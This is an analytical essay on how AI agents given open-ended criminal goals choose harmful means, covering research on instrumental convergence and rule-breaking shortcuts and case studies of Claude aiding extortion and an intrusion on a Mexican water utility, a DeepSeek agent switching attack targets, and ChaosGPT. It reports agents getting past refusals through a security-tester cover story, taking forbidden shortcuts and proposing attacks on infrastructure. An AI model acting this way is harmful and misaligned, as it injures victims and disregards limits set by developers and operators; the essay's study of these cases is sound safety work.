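# Harmful means that AI agents choose when given open-ended criminal goals

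## What an open-ended criminal goal is, and what is disputed

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Its operator is the person or group that gives it the goal, and its developer is the company that trained the model. Some criminal operators give the agent a detailed list of things to do, and use it much like any other tool. Others name only the result they want, such as access to a particular network or the largest possible payout. An instruction that names a result but not the permitted ways of reaching it is an open-ended goal. The agent then chooses the means, which include the targets, the methods and the intermediate aims (subgoals) that it adopts on the way.

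People disagree about how to classify cases in which an agent chooses means worse than anything the operator asked for. For example, an agent sent to extort money might destroy the data it was meant to ransom, or pick a victim whom the operator would have left alone. Some see this as similar to misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or disregards limits against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Others see it as the ordinary result of a vague order. If vagueness explains the harm, criminals can fix the problem by writing better instructions, and honest users can learn little from these cases. But honest users face the same problem if agents disregard limits that they have good reason to recognise.

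### From one instruction to a plan

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone wraps it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model the goal, and the model writes a next step that the program can execute, such as a search or a command. The program executes the step and feeds the output back to the model, which uses it to write another step. This continues until the model outputs that the goal is met or someone stops it, and no human has to review the steps in between. AutoGPT made this design popular in the spring of 2023. The user supplied one high-level goal, and the model wrote and carried out the plan, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained.

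No program can execute "get access" directly, so the model has to break it into questions (which machines exist, which of them is weakest, whose account would open it), and each question depends on the previous answer. After ten steps, the agent may be working on a subgoal that the operator has never seen. "Maximise payout" is even more open-ended because it has no finishing point. The agent chooses whom to target, what to steal and what to threaten by making its own forecasts of which choices will bring in the most money.

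ChaosGPT, an early public agent of this type, was an instance of AutoGPT that a user set up in April 2023. Outlook Business listed its five goals: to destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and attain immortality. The user chose "continuous" mode, in which the program runs until it has finished its task. According to Vice, the agent adopted the subgoal of finding the most destructive weapons available, searched Google and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It tried to enlist a second agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered that it stood for peace. Futurism reported that ChaosGPT told this agent to ignore its programming, without success. According to The Decoder, ChaosGPT then concluded that it needed more power to obtain such a weapon, and that the way to get power was to manipulate people on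 Twitter, within the law. The only result was a combative Twitter account. The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because the user had already listed dominance and manipulation among the goals. The agent's decision to stay within the law is also some evidence against a tendency to choose harmful means, since none of the five goals required it.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer for harmless users. They observed that these users typically name the end state they want without constraining how the agent gets there. They argue that listing every constraint is infeasible and would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in plain language. They distinguish two problems that can result: underspecification, where the instruction omits limits or preferences that the user has, and delegation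 of control, where the user gives the agent more freedom to decide than is safe. A criminal who types "get access" may be doing both. The difference matters here because only underspecification involves a preference that the agent can violate, and an operator who does not care who gets hurt has no such preference to omit.

### The argument and the reply

The case for seeing misalignment in an agent's harmful choices runs as follows.

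1. An open-ended criminal goal omits limits that the operator has.
2. The agent ranks the available plans by how well they serve the goal as stated.
3. Some of the plans that rank highest cause harm that the operator did not choose.
4. An agent that carries out such a plan resembles a misaligned one, since it pursues its task at the expense of something that the person directing it cares about.

The reply is that any vague instruction produces results its author did not want, whether a person or a machine carries it out. The fault lies in the instruction, and one more sentence from the operator would have fixed it.

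Someone who gives this reply can accept the first three premises and dispute only the resemblance, so evidence that an agent did something its operator disliked will not show which side is right. The two sides expect different things once the agent learns of the limit or could easily have worked it out.

### Three plans and one unmentioned cost

Suppose an agent has found three ways to extort money, and its operator's only instruction was "maximise payout". The operator also fears police attention and would pay to avoid it, so both the payout and the police attention can be measured in the same unit, say thousands of dollars.

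| Plan | Payout | Cost the operator never mentioned | Payout minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 130 | −30 |

The options rank C, B, A under the stated goal, so the agent carries out C. The operator would have picked B, and would have preferred doing nothing, which scores zero, to carrying out C.

The agent needs only a rough idea of how much the operator cares about the unmentioned cost to avoid this. Suppose it subtracts that cost multiplied by a weight *w*, where *w* = 0 means it ignores the cost and *w* = 1 means it cares as much as the operator does. Plan C stays ahead of plan B only while 100 − 130*w* is greater than 70 − 20*w*, or while *w* is below 30/110 (about 0.27). Plan B then stays ahead of plan A until *w* reaches 2. The agent therefore makes the right choice if it assumes anything from roughly a quarter of the operator's real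 concern to double it. A closer call requires a better guess. If plan C cost 60 instead of 130, the operator would still prefer B, by 50 to 40, but the agent would need a weight above 0.75 to choose it. So for a fixed difference in payout, the worse the outcome would be for the operator, the less accurate the agent's guess has to be to avoid it. A vague instruction is therefore a good excuse for small disappointments but a poorer one for disasters, at least if the agent can make such guesses at all.

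The outcome in the example also depends on the agent's ability. An agent not clever enough to find plan C would respond to the same careless instruction with plan B. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a far more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them, as "maximise payout" does. Under the conditions they set out, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises almost any fixed consequentialist objective brings about a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results from the same flawed objective. They count an outcome as catastrophic, as plan C is on a household scale, if the agent performs far enough below a policy that contains no information about the world or the designer's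 wishes.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason why quantities left out of an objective would fall rather than merely drift. It models a world with several attributes that a person values, all drawing on limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Its first theorem states that if the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so the optimisation would not have settled. The paper's worked example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being) whose squares may add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each and a total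 of 20. If the objective is the sum of revenue and engagement alone, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total is 14.1. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the general point in 2014 that an optimiser will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values, in a statement that appears in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*.

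The theorem gives a reason to expect harm only where sparing a victim would lower the agent's payout. It also assumes that the agent ranks plans only by the stated goal, which is the second premise of the argument. It is not obvious that language models do this, because they learn from human text and pick up much of what people usually mean by a request. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best. Thorstad asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no, citing the suffering this would cause.

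A model's answers in chat are weak evidence of how it will act as an agent forty steps into a task. Jones and colleagues tested agents with AutoElicit, a program that makes small changes to the wording of harmless computer tasks, then revises the wording based on what the agent does. On operating system tasks, it elicited harmful actions from Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for up to 72.5% of the initial variations. In one case, an agent asked to set up a single restricted account loosened the login rules for the whole machine. The percentage measures how often a deliberate search finds a failure, so it greatly overstates how often an ordinary user would see one. But it is evidence against the idea that a model that reasons well about hypothetical tumours will show the same restraint when operating a computer.

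Some means recur whatever the goal is, as writers on advanced AI predicted long before agents of this kind existed. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) argued that without very careful design, a robot built only to play chess would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and steal resources, since each of these would let it play more chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The aims Bostrom discussed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Thorstad objects that an agent may not pursue power just because power would help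 it, since agents have other goals as well. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. In criminal cases the thesis explains why passwords, footholds and funds turn up as subgoals under quite different instructions. It does not show that anything has gone wrong, since a human burglar on the same job would want them too.

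### Four readings of a means that nobody requested

When an agent does something harmful that its operator never specified, at least four different things may have happened. We will use Plan C to tell them apart.

In an *approved choice*, the operator left the matter open and approves on learning what the agent did. In that case, the cost column in the table was an outsider's wrong guess about the operator. The harm to the victims is just as real, but the agent did what its operator wanted.

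The agent may have made a *mistake*. For example, it may have wrongly expected plan C to attract no attention, or deleted files because it falsely believed that a copy existed. Jones and colleagues identify mistakes by what the agent was trying to do. If an agent understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks "Delete" instead of "Save", it has made a mistake that more skill would prevent. Some mistakes involve a proxy, which is something the agent pursues in place of the result wanted, such as encrypting records instead of getting a ransom paid. JadePuffer, ransomware that left nothing to sell back, may be an example. A proxy is not always a mistake, however, because an agent may keep pursuing one even when it has every reason to see that doing so no longer serves the result wanted.

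Alternatively, the operator may have had an *unstated limit* that the agent respects once told. This is pure underspecification, and it is the reading that the reply to the argument refers to. Adding one sentence about the police turns C into B.

The last possibility is *persistence*, in which the agent continues after learning that the operator objects, whether from the instruction, a correction or a document. The appeal to vagueness fails here because the agent knows the limit.

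A single incident seldom shows which reading is right. The obvious test is to tell the agent about the limit and run it again. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a similar test, with honest operators instead of criminal ones. The researchers gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget credits without approval, and varied the rules and circumstances. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. When the rules plainly forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. Vague rules raised the rate by 4.8 percentage points, and rules that permitted the shortcut raised it by 6.2. When the shortcut was still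 forbidden but the official route was blocked, agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference.

Vague rules therefore made a difference, but having no permitted way to succeed made a bigger one. The researchers confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts in service of the task, and in 69 of them the agent had first opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the boundary. Not all of these are persistence. In about 18 of the 86 cases the rules permitted the shortcut, and in others the rules were vague. An agent that opened rules plainly forbidding the shortcut and took it anyway does look persistent, though it may not have absorbed what it opened. This reservation matters because, in a small follow-up on blocked tasks, Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when reminded of the policy.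 The rule was already in the policy, so the limit was not strictly unstated, but the agents mostly kept to it only after the reminder. There is evidently a middle ground between an unstated limit and persistence, where the limit is on record but has little effect on what the agent does. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also warn that a shortcut alone does not reveal the motive behind it.

### Misaligned with whom?

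Definitions of misalignment usually assume a single human perspective. Thorstad compares several definitions, some of which locate the fault in an agent's goals and others in its behaviour, and finds that they share the idea of something unintended or undesirable from a human perspective. When an agent is given a criminal goal, there are at least two human perspectives, the operator's and the developer's, and they conflict from the start.

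*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, classifies harms from the developer's point of view. Misuse occurs when a user intentionally has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know would follow and that the user neither asked for nor intended. A fourth area, structural risk, covers harms that arise among many parties with no single one at fault. The paper uses "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing if it could in principle predict the reason for its harmful output, which means the reason lies in the model or its training, even if the model could not put that reason into words. An agent that jokes about death, unaware that its user is at a funeral,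 has made a mistake because it lacks the relevant fact altogether.

Shah and colleagues say explicitly that the areas overlap, and with a criminal operator they overlap almost completely. An agent that knowingly helps with extortion is a case of misuse. It also meets the wording for misalignment, because the developer did not want the extortion, even if the agent does exactly what the criminal wants. The category of mistakes also fits awkwardly, because the user did intend harm, though perhaps not the harm that occurred. The scheme is meant to help a developer choose safeguards, and these overlaps and awkward fits do not make it unsuitable for that purpose. But it cannot settle whether an agent escaped its operator's control, because its categories do not depend on whether the operator got what they wanted.

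Calling an agent misaligned therefore requires naming the party whose intentions it acted against. Misuse is harm that a person brings about by directing an AI system to cause it. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims, or disregard of limits, contrary to what a named party (the operator or the developer) intends. The four readings differ little when judged against the intentions of a developer that forbids the crime, since the agent should not have been carrying out the task at all. They differ more when judged against the operator's intentions. A choice the operator approves of is not misalignment. A mistake and an unstated limit both leave the operator with an unwanted result, but the agent has not disregarded a limit it knew of in either case. Persistence is misalignment with the operator in the full sense, because the agent disregards a limit it knows of.

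Misalignment with a criminal operator can be desirable. An agent that refuses to attack a hospital defies its operator but does what its developer wants. Misalignment is worrying when the agent adds a harm that neither party wanted, because neither the operator's orders nor the developer's rules can explain it.

Reducing the risk of misalignment can also increase the risk of misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks, but argue that aligned ones would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make that misuse more likely, although alignment need not do so in principle. In the table of plans, for example, training the agent to infer a user's unspoken worries would lead it to choose plan B, which would leave the criminal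 50 ahead instead of 30 behind.

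## Criminals who let Claude choose what to steal and what to demand

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed an extortion campaign that it tracks as GTG-2002. A criminal had used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running Claude as an agent in a terminal, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. The criminal did not lock the victims' files, as ransomware does. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic's summary puts some ransom demands above $500,000, but its more detailed account of the ransom notes gives a range of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

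The operator kept standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and maintains that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions. The reconstruction Anthropic published looks more directive. It includes a seven-step checklist for each new network, requires one method of guessing passwords once the agent has found user accounts, and stresses stealth. The file also included a method for ranking targets and a cover story that the operator was a security tester working under support contracts. The published version is fairly detailed on technique, but it doesn't set a price or explain which stolen records would be worth most.

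### Who made which choice

The table shows which choices Anthropic attributes to the operator and which to Claude. Some of the operator's entries are based on excerpts about single sessions, so they may not hold for every victim.

| Choice | What the operator supplied | What Anthropic attributes to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Theft, followed by extortion or sale on the black market | Nothing |
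| Victims | Some access details, the ranking scheme, an order to move on to the next victim | Scans that found thousands of possible entry points, sorted by country and technology |
| Way in | Preferred methods | How best to penetrate each network |
| Data | In one case, requests for password databases, financial systems and citizen records | Which data to take, and how to organise it for sale |
| Price | Nothing reported | Ransom amounts based on the victim's finances |
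| Demand | A request for anonymous channels | The wording, the deadlines and threats fitted to each victim |

The operator chose the crime, and Claude decided much of the rest, most clearly the size of the ransom. Claude analysed the financial data it had stolen to work out a suitable amount, then wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's own figures and employee numbers. It set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time, and based its threats on the regulations that applied to the victim's sector.

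Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans". The published example lists four ways to make money from an organisation with donors and an endowment: extorting the organisation, selling its data, blackmailing its major donors one by one, or combining all of these. It estimates the likely revenue and, for direct extortion, the chance of success. It recommends a phased approach that starts with the organisation itself.

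### Suggestions and decisions

Accounts of AI-run crime often use "the AI decided" for both suggestions and decisions. A plan with four options and a recommendation is a suggestion, because it has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent makes a decision when it picks an option and carries it out without waiting for anyone to accept it. The difference matters a great deal for the question of misalignment, because an operator who reads and accepts a harmful suggestion has made the harm part of the order, while one who finds out afterwards has not, even if they then approve of it.

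In the extortion campaign, Claude both acted on its own choices and made suggestions to the operator. According to one published excerpt, the operator had disabled confirmations, the points at which Claude Code stops and asks for permission, so Claude's choice of which machine to try next took effect immediately. The profit plan was a suggestion. The ransom amounts are harder to classify because Anthropic says Claude worked them out but does not report whether the operator checked or changed them before the notes appeared on victims' screens.

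Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", a remark reprinted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Claude could have done all of that work while a human made the important choices. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, called the espionage campaign a significant escalation from the extortion case. Even in that campaign, humans kept the main authorisations, such as when to move from reconnaissance to attack, so the extortionist probably kept at least as much control as the spies did.

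The approved choice fits this campaign best of the four readings of a means that nobody requested. The operator asked for money, left the details to Claude and kept using it on one victim after another. Anthropic published nothing that shows the operator objecting to a target, a theft or a demand, so there is no evidence that Claude persisted despite an objection.

The other two readings are possible, but little evidence supports them. Claude may have made mistakes, such as setting ransoms that victims would never pay, but Anthropic does not report what anyone paid. The operator may also have had a limit in mind without stating it at first. One excerpt lists several commercial companies as abandoned targets, without explaining who abandoned them or why. The operator may have called Claude off, in which case the list is evidence of a limit that Claude then respected. Claude may instead have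 dropped the companies because they were too hard to break into, which would be another choice the operator left to it.

The absence of objections from the operator is only weak evidence of approval, since Anthropic was writing to warn defenders about misuse and had no particular reason to include a criminal's disagreements with an agent. But Claude's restraint also suggests that it stayed within what the operator wanted. After one break-in, Claude wrote a report listing what its access made possible, including destroying backups, encrypting the whole network and altering customer records, but Anthropic does not describe it doing any of these things. An agent that had taken "make money" as permission for anything might have destroyed the backups first, because that would have put more pressure on the victim.

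Claude did badly when judged against its developer's intentions. The security-testing cover story might excuse some of the break-ins, since testers do break into their clients' networks, but it cannot excuse the ransom notes, because security testing does not involve blackmailing a client's donors.

### The water utility near Monterrey

In the extortion campaign, Claude chose among means of the kind the operator had asked for. Claude went further in an intrusion in Mexico a few months later, picking out a target that the attacker had apparently not been looking for.

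Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Mexican government bodies. The Israeli start-up Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials in late February. Gambit counted nine government victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 plus a water utility. The attacker told Claude in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate the theft of data. Claude first warned the attacker about malicious intent but later complied, according to the news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that after the first refusals, the attacker pasted a long cheat sheet for security testers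 into CLAUDE.md, and every later session started from it.

Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, to examine the part of the campaign aimed at the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The attacker had got into the utility's office network in January 2026. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker then told Claude to gather intelligence across that network, and Claude came across a server that hosted an industrial gateway. Such a gateway connects office computers to operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, and staff can reach it through a web page.

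Nobody had asked Claude to look for such a system. Dragos says that Claude had no earlier context about industrial control and the attacker had no prior aim of reaching it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which draws on Dragos's full report, adds that Claude classed the gateway as valuable because of its relevance to critical national infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Claude noticed that a single password protected the login page and recommended automated guessing as the best way in. It then read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords. Two rounds of guessing failed, and the attacker turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone reached the utility's control systems.

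Claude probably suggested the password attack and the attacker accepted it, or at least let it go ahead, but none of these accounts reproduces the attacker's reply. Dragos says Claude executed the attack, while SecurityWeek says Claude first recommended it and then directed it. HEAL Security's *Hackers Used Claude AI to Attack on Water and Drainage Utility Systems* says Claude advised the attackers to carry it out. It also reprints the caption of a Dragos image in which Claude's response identifies the gateway as "the most promising next step", a phrase that reads as a proposal. The attack took place in two rounds, so the attacker probably had a chance to stop it after the first.

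Check Point Research reports 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands executed by the AI across the campaign's 34 sessions. That averages one prompt for about every five commands and 32 prompts per session, which also suggests that the attacker was seldom away from the keyboard for long. There may still have been long unattended stretches, and the password guessing may have been one of them.

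Dragos judged that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology and that the AI provided it. Such a person could accept or reject Claude's suggestion to target the gateway, but could hardly have weighed what tampering with a city's water supply might lead to. The attacker had the final say, but the idea and the reasons for it came from Claude. Targeting the gateway could have caused serious harm, and it is fair to count it as a harmful means that the operator never specified.

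It is much less clear that Claude's suggestion resembles misalignment with the operator. If the attacker accepted it, it counts as an approved choice, as in the extortion campaign. It could arguably still be a mistake. This campaign was mostly about stealing data, and a gateway to pumps and drains is not an obvious place to find any, so Claude may have been using targets' importance as a proxy for their usefulness to the attacker. But the attacker's wider aims are unknown, and somebody who had broken into that many government bodies may well have wanted a way into the water supply too.

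The cover story is a simpler explanation. According to HEAL Security, the attackers had presented their requests as authorised security testing. A genuine tester who found a path from the office network to the water controls would put it at the top of the list for the client, for the same reason Claude gave. Up to that point, Claude was doing the job as described to it. But a genuine tester would want the client's permission before guessing passwords on the gateway, because that meant going near live equipment. The attacker's reply is missing, so it is unclear whether Claude waited for permission.

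An action described as "unprompted" can still come from the operator's instructions. Check Point Research describes an attack on a civil registry server in the same campaign, after which Claude took further steps that no prompt had requested, including covering its tracks. Those steps were consistent with the cheat sheet in CLAUDE.md. Dragos found that Claude had no context about industrial systems, which makes this explanation less likely for the gateway but does not rule it out, because general advice to look for the most valuable machines would have been enough to lead Claude there.

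The attacker also fed stolen material to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and used the results to set tasks for new Claude sessions. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said that ChatGPT had produced thousands of reports that gave the human operator the exact internal targets to attack next, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. OpenAI described the same work more modestly, as analysis and summarisation, in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Even by Simpson's account, these were suggestions to a person who then chose what to pass on. Gambit also found several victims whose systems the attackers had entered manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

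### Selected excerpts and missing prompts

Almost all the evidence for the extortion campaign comes from Anthropic, the company whose model the criminal used. Anthropic labels its excerpts "simulated" and in many places replaces the text with a description in brackets. It has good reasons to withhold the real prompts, which would help other criminals and might identify victims, but outsiders therefore cannot check the attributions in the table. "Claude determined the ransom" could mean that Claude brought up the subject of price, or that the operator asked for a figure, rejected two and accepted a third, and the ransom note would be the same either way.

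According to Check Point Research, independent researchers publicly disputed Anthropic's later disclosure of the espionage campaign because it contained no technical traces that others could look for in their own systems. For the extortion campaign, Anthropic shared technical indicators with key partners. These can confirm that the break-ins happened, but not whether Claude or the criminals chose what to steal and what to demand.

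The Mexican record is better because an outside company recovered it from servers the attacker controlled. Dragos examined more than 350 items from it, but most were malicious scripts, which show what an agent built but not who decided to aim it at a particular machine. The sessions would show who decided if they include what the attacker typed between Claude's recommendation and the first password attempt.

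Dragos also has a commercial interest here. It sells protection for industrial systems, and a story in which AI leads ordinary hackers to water controls helps its business. But Dragos also wrote that it does not currently see autonomous AI compromising or disrupting infrastructure, and that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated the danger. The rest of its account is more believable because these statements don't help its sales.

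Both cases are also unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, selected because they had enough detail to classify. In 574 of them (69%), the user had Claude help develop attack tools or similar capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, where an agent has the most to decide. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

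Even these figures do not show how often the agent made the choices. Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observations using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It has an entry for moving through a network, but does not yet have one for an AI changing course there without human instruction.

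## A DeepSeek agent that changed its targets after one instruction

On 7 May 2026, while still outside its victims' networks, an agent gave up on one product as a target, looked for a more promising one and began probing a new set of machines. It did this without further human instruction. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a log of the session and published its analysis on 30 July.

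The operator uses the names knaithe and KnYuan and describes himself as a security researcher. Unit 42 traced him to Zhuhai, in southern China, and regards him as an opportunist. His agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, inside an open-source program called Hermes Agent. The program gave the model a terminal and a library of reusable procedures, and he sent it orders over Telegram. DeepSeek wrote the code, assessed the vulnerabilities and picked the targets.

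### The session

The operator set one task at the start of the session, and Unit 42 recovered no later input from him. According to *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), an article by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre at the University of Texas, he sent one instruction over Telegram and "walked away". The article does not include the instruction, and his walking away is an inference. He may have followed the session on his phone and seen no reason to step in, in which case he tacitly accepted each change of target.

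The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code for a known flaw and found 84 Langflow installations through FOFA, a search engine for machines exposed to the internet. A scan found one running a vulnerable version, but the attack also required settings that machine didn't have. The agent wrote: "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0. Search for larger-scale vulns." The note reads more like a rough estimate of how many machines the agent could get into than a sign that it had become "bored with its target", as UT Austin RSOC put it.

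The agent then used FOFA to compare how widely ten product families were installed. It searched the code-sharing site GitHub for attacks on vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026 and sorted the results by how many stars users had given them. After weighing severity, number of installations and ease of attack, it chose n8n, a popular tool for automating office workflows. The attack code for n8n had 258 stars, and the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10. The switch raised the number of potential victims from 84 to 647,017. The agent then narrowed the list again.

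| Stage | Machines |
|---|---|
| n8n installations that FOFA listed worldwide | 647,017 |
| Those in China | 25,209 |
| Addresses the agent sampled | about 100 |
| Addresses it probed to learn the version | roughly 40 |
| Machines running a vulnerable version | 3 |
| Machines it compromised | 0 |

Most of the machines it probed were unreachable or did not respond. One of the three vulnerable machines looked promising until the agent reread the attack code and noticed that the attack would not work on pages behind a login. All the relevant pages on that machine required one. The agent scanned more than 50 of the remaining Chinese targets and found nothing suitable. The log ends there, so it is unclear whether the agent stopped, moved on to a third product or asked the operator what to do.

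The agent relied on two poor proxies when it chose n8n. It counted all installations instead of those it could enter, and it took the code's stars as a sign that other attackers were using it widely. The agent had just seen with Langflow that a vulnerable version is useless to an attacker without the right settings, but it did not check what settings the n8n attack required until it had picked its targets. This looks like ordinary carelessness about the task.

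Unit 42 concludes that the agent failed narrowly, since less cautious settings would have let it in. We can't tell from the numbers whether this is right. The agent seems to have checked around 90 Chinese machines without success. If those were a random sample, the share open to the attack could still be as high as about 3%, or some 800 machines in China alone. Unit 42 also claims that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual targeting work in minutes. This is hard to believe, because the work consisted of a few database searches and version checks on about 40 addresses. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against attacks of this kind.

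### What the operator did by hand

Every success Unit 42 confirmed came from attacks the operator ran himself. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages access to company networks, and ran commands on 11 machines that hosted Marimo, a programming tool. He also attacked nine web servers and three VPN gateways, with no confirmed result. His most persistent attack was on a government body in Malaysia. It lasted several days, during which he adjusted his method and later hid behind a proxy service. The automated runs were never that persistent, according to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*.

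Even the manual attacks achieved fairly little. "Overall, they weren't very successful," Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat research, told IT Brew in *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

The published totals combine autonomous and manual attacks, which makes it easy to credit the agent with more than it did. The campaign's figure of more than 460 targets covers both kinds. Unit 42's summary also describes the agent's research as leading it to seven higher-value vulnerabilities, but the detailed list in the same report marks only two of its seven entries, Langflow and n8n, as autonomous. The other five are labelled manual, including the one for the flaw that led to the stolen data.

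The attacks described as "manual" may still have involved AI. The operator had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders where he developed his attacks. Unit 42 noted that these folders matched his successful campaigns, but it found no Codex chat logs and could not verify that he used Codex there. UT Austin RSOC therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that he did not use Codex for attacks. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. Codex may have written some of the code, but Unit 42 says the operator chose the victims in these attacks.

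### What he had left open

The operator seems to have wanted the agent to find its own targets. He had written a procedure that told DeepSeek how to search the internet with his FOFA script, and had connected a server that let the agent turn plain-language requests into FOFA searches and generate vulnerability scans. He would have had little use for any of this if he wanted the agent to attack one known machine. He had also configured his AI tools to run commands without asking his permission.

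He had given DeepSeek similar work before. His GitHub project 1DayNews collects newly disclosed flaws from 17 sources, has DeepSeek pick out the exploitable ones and sends him alerts over Telegram. Security Affairs says he was comfortable leaving judgement calls to a language model well before this campaign. In the 7 May session, the agent made much the same judgement and then acted on it.

On the available evidence, the agent's switch from Langflow to n8n was most likely within what the operator allowed. Providing search tools did not by itself permit the agent to attack whatever it found, and n8n was off limits if the task was to attack only Langflow. But it would be odd to assemble those tools for an attack on Langflow alone. In the notes that Unit 42 quotes, the agent also treats finding a bigger target as the obvious next step and shows no sign of reasoning its way around a restriction.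 UT Austin RSOC writes that no human told the agent to do any of this. That may be true of n8n in particular, but it is misleading about the search for new targets, which the operator had prepared for in some detail.

It is harder to tell whether the operator wanted to attack machines in China. He lives there, so he has a reason to prefer victims in other countries, whose police would have more trouble reaching him. His manual attacks had confirmed victims in three countries, and his most determined effort was against a foreign government. But according to Unit 42, the agent's runs hit Chinese systems indiscriminately. If the operator wanted to spare Chinese machines but didn't say so, the agent crossed a limit he hadn't stated.

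There are less interesting explanations for the Chinese targets. The task may have asked for them, his search procedure may have pointed the agent to them, or he may have wanted nearby machines to practise on. Someone with the log could learn more by adding a line that rules out Chinese machines and rerunning the agent from the point where it chose n8n.

The agent chose to sample about 100 of the 25,209 addresses, which also spared nearly all the potential victims. Unit 42 writes that the operator "appeared to allow" this narrowing, probably to save computing resources. An agent that samples to save money would attack more machines if computing got cheaper, so the small number is not evidence that it cared about the victims.

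### The file server in the wrong folder

Unit 42 could study all this because the agent exposed its operator's files. In response to a command sent over Telegram, it started a file server, a program that lets other computers download files, in the operator's home folder instead of a folder set aside for sharing. Anyone who found the server could read his access keys, attack scripts, target lists, command history and session logs. Unit 42 judged the exposure unintentional, in part because he had been careful elsewhere, such as by emptying the folders of attack code after use and turning off Codex's storage of conversations.

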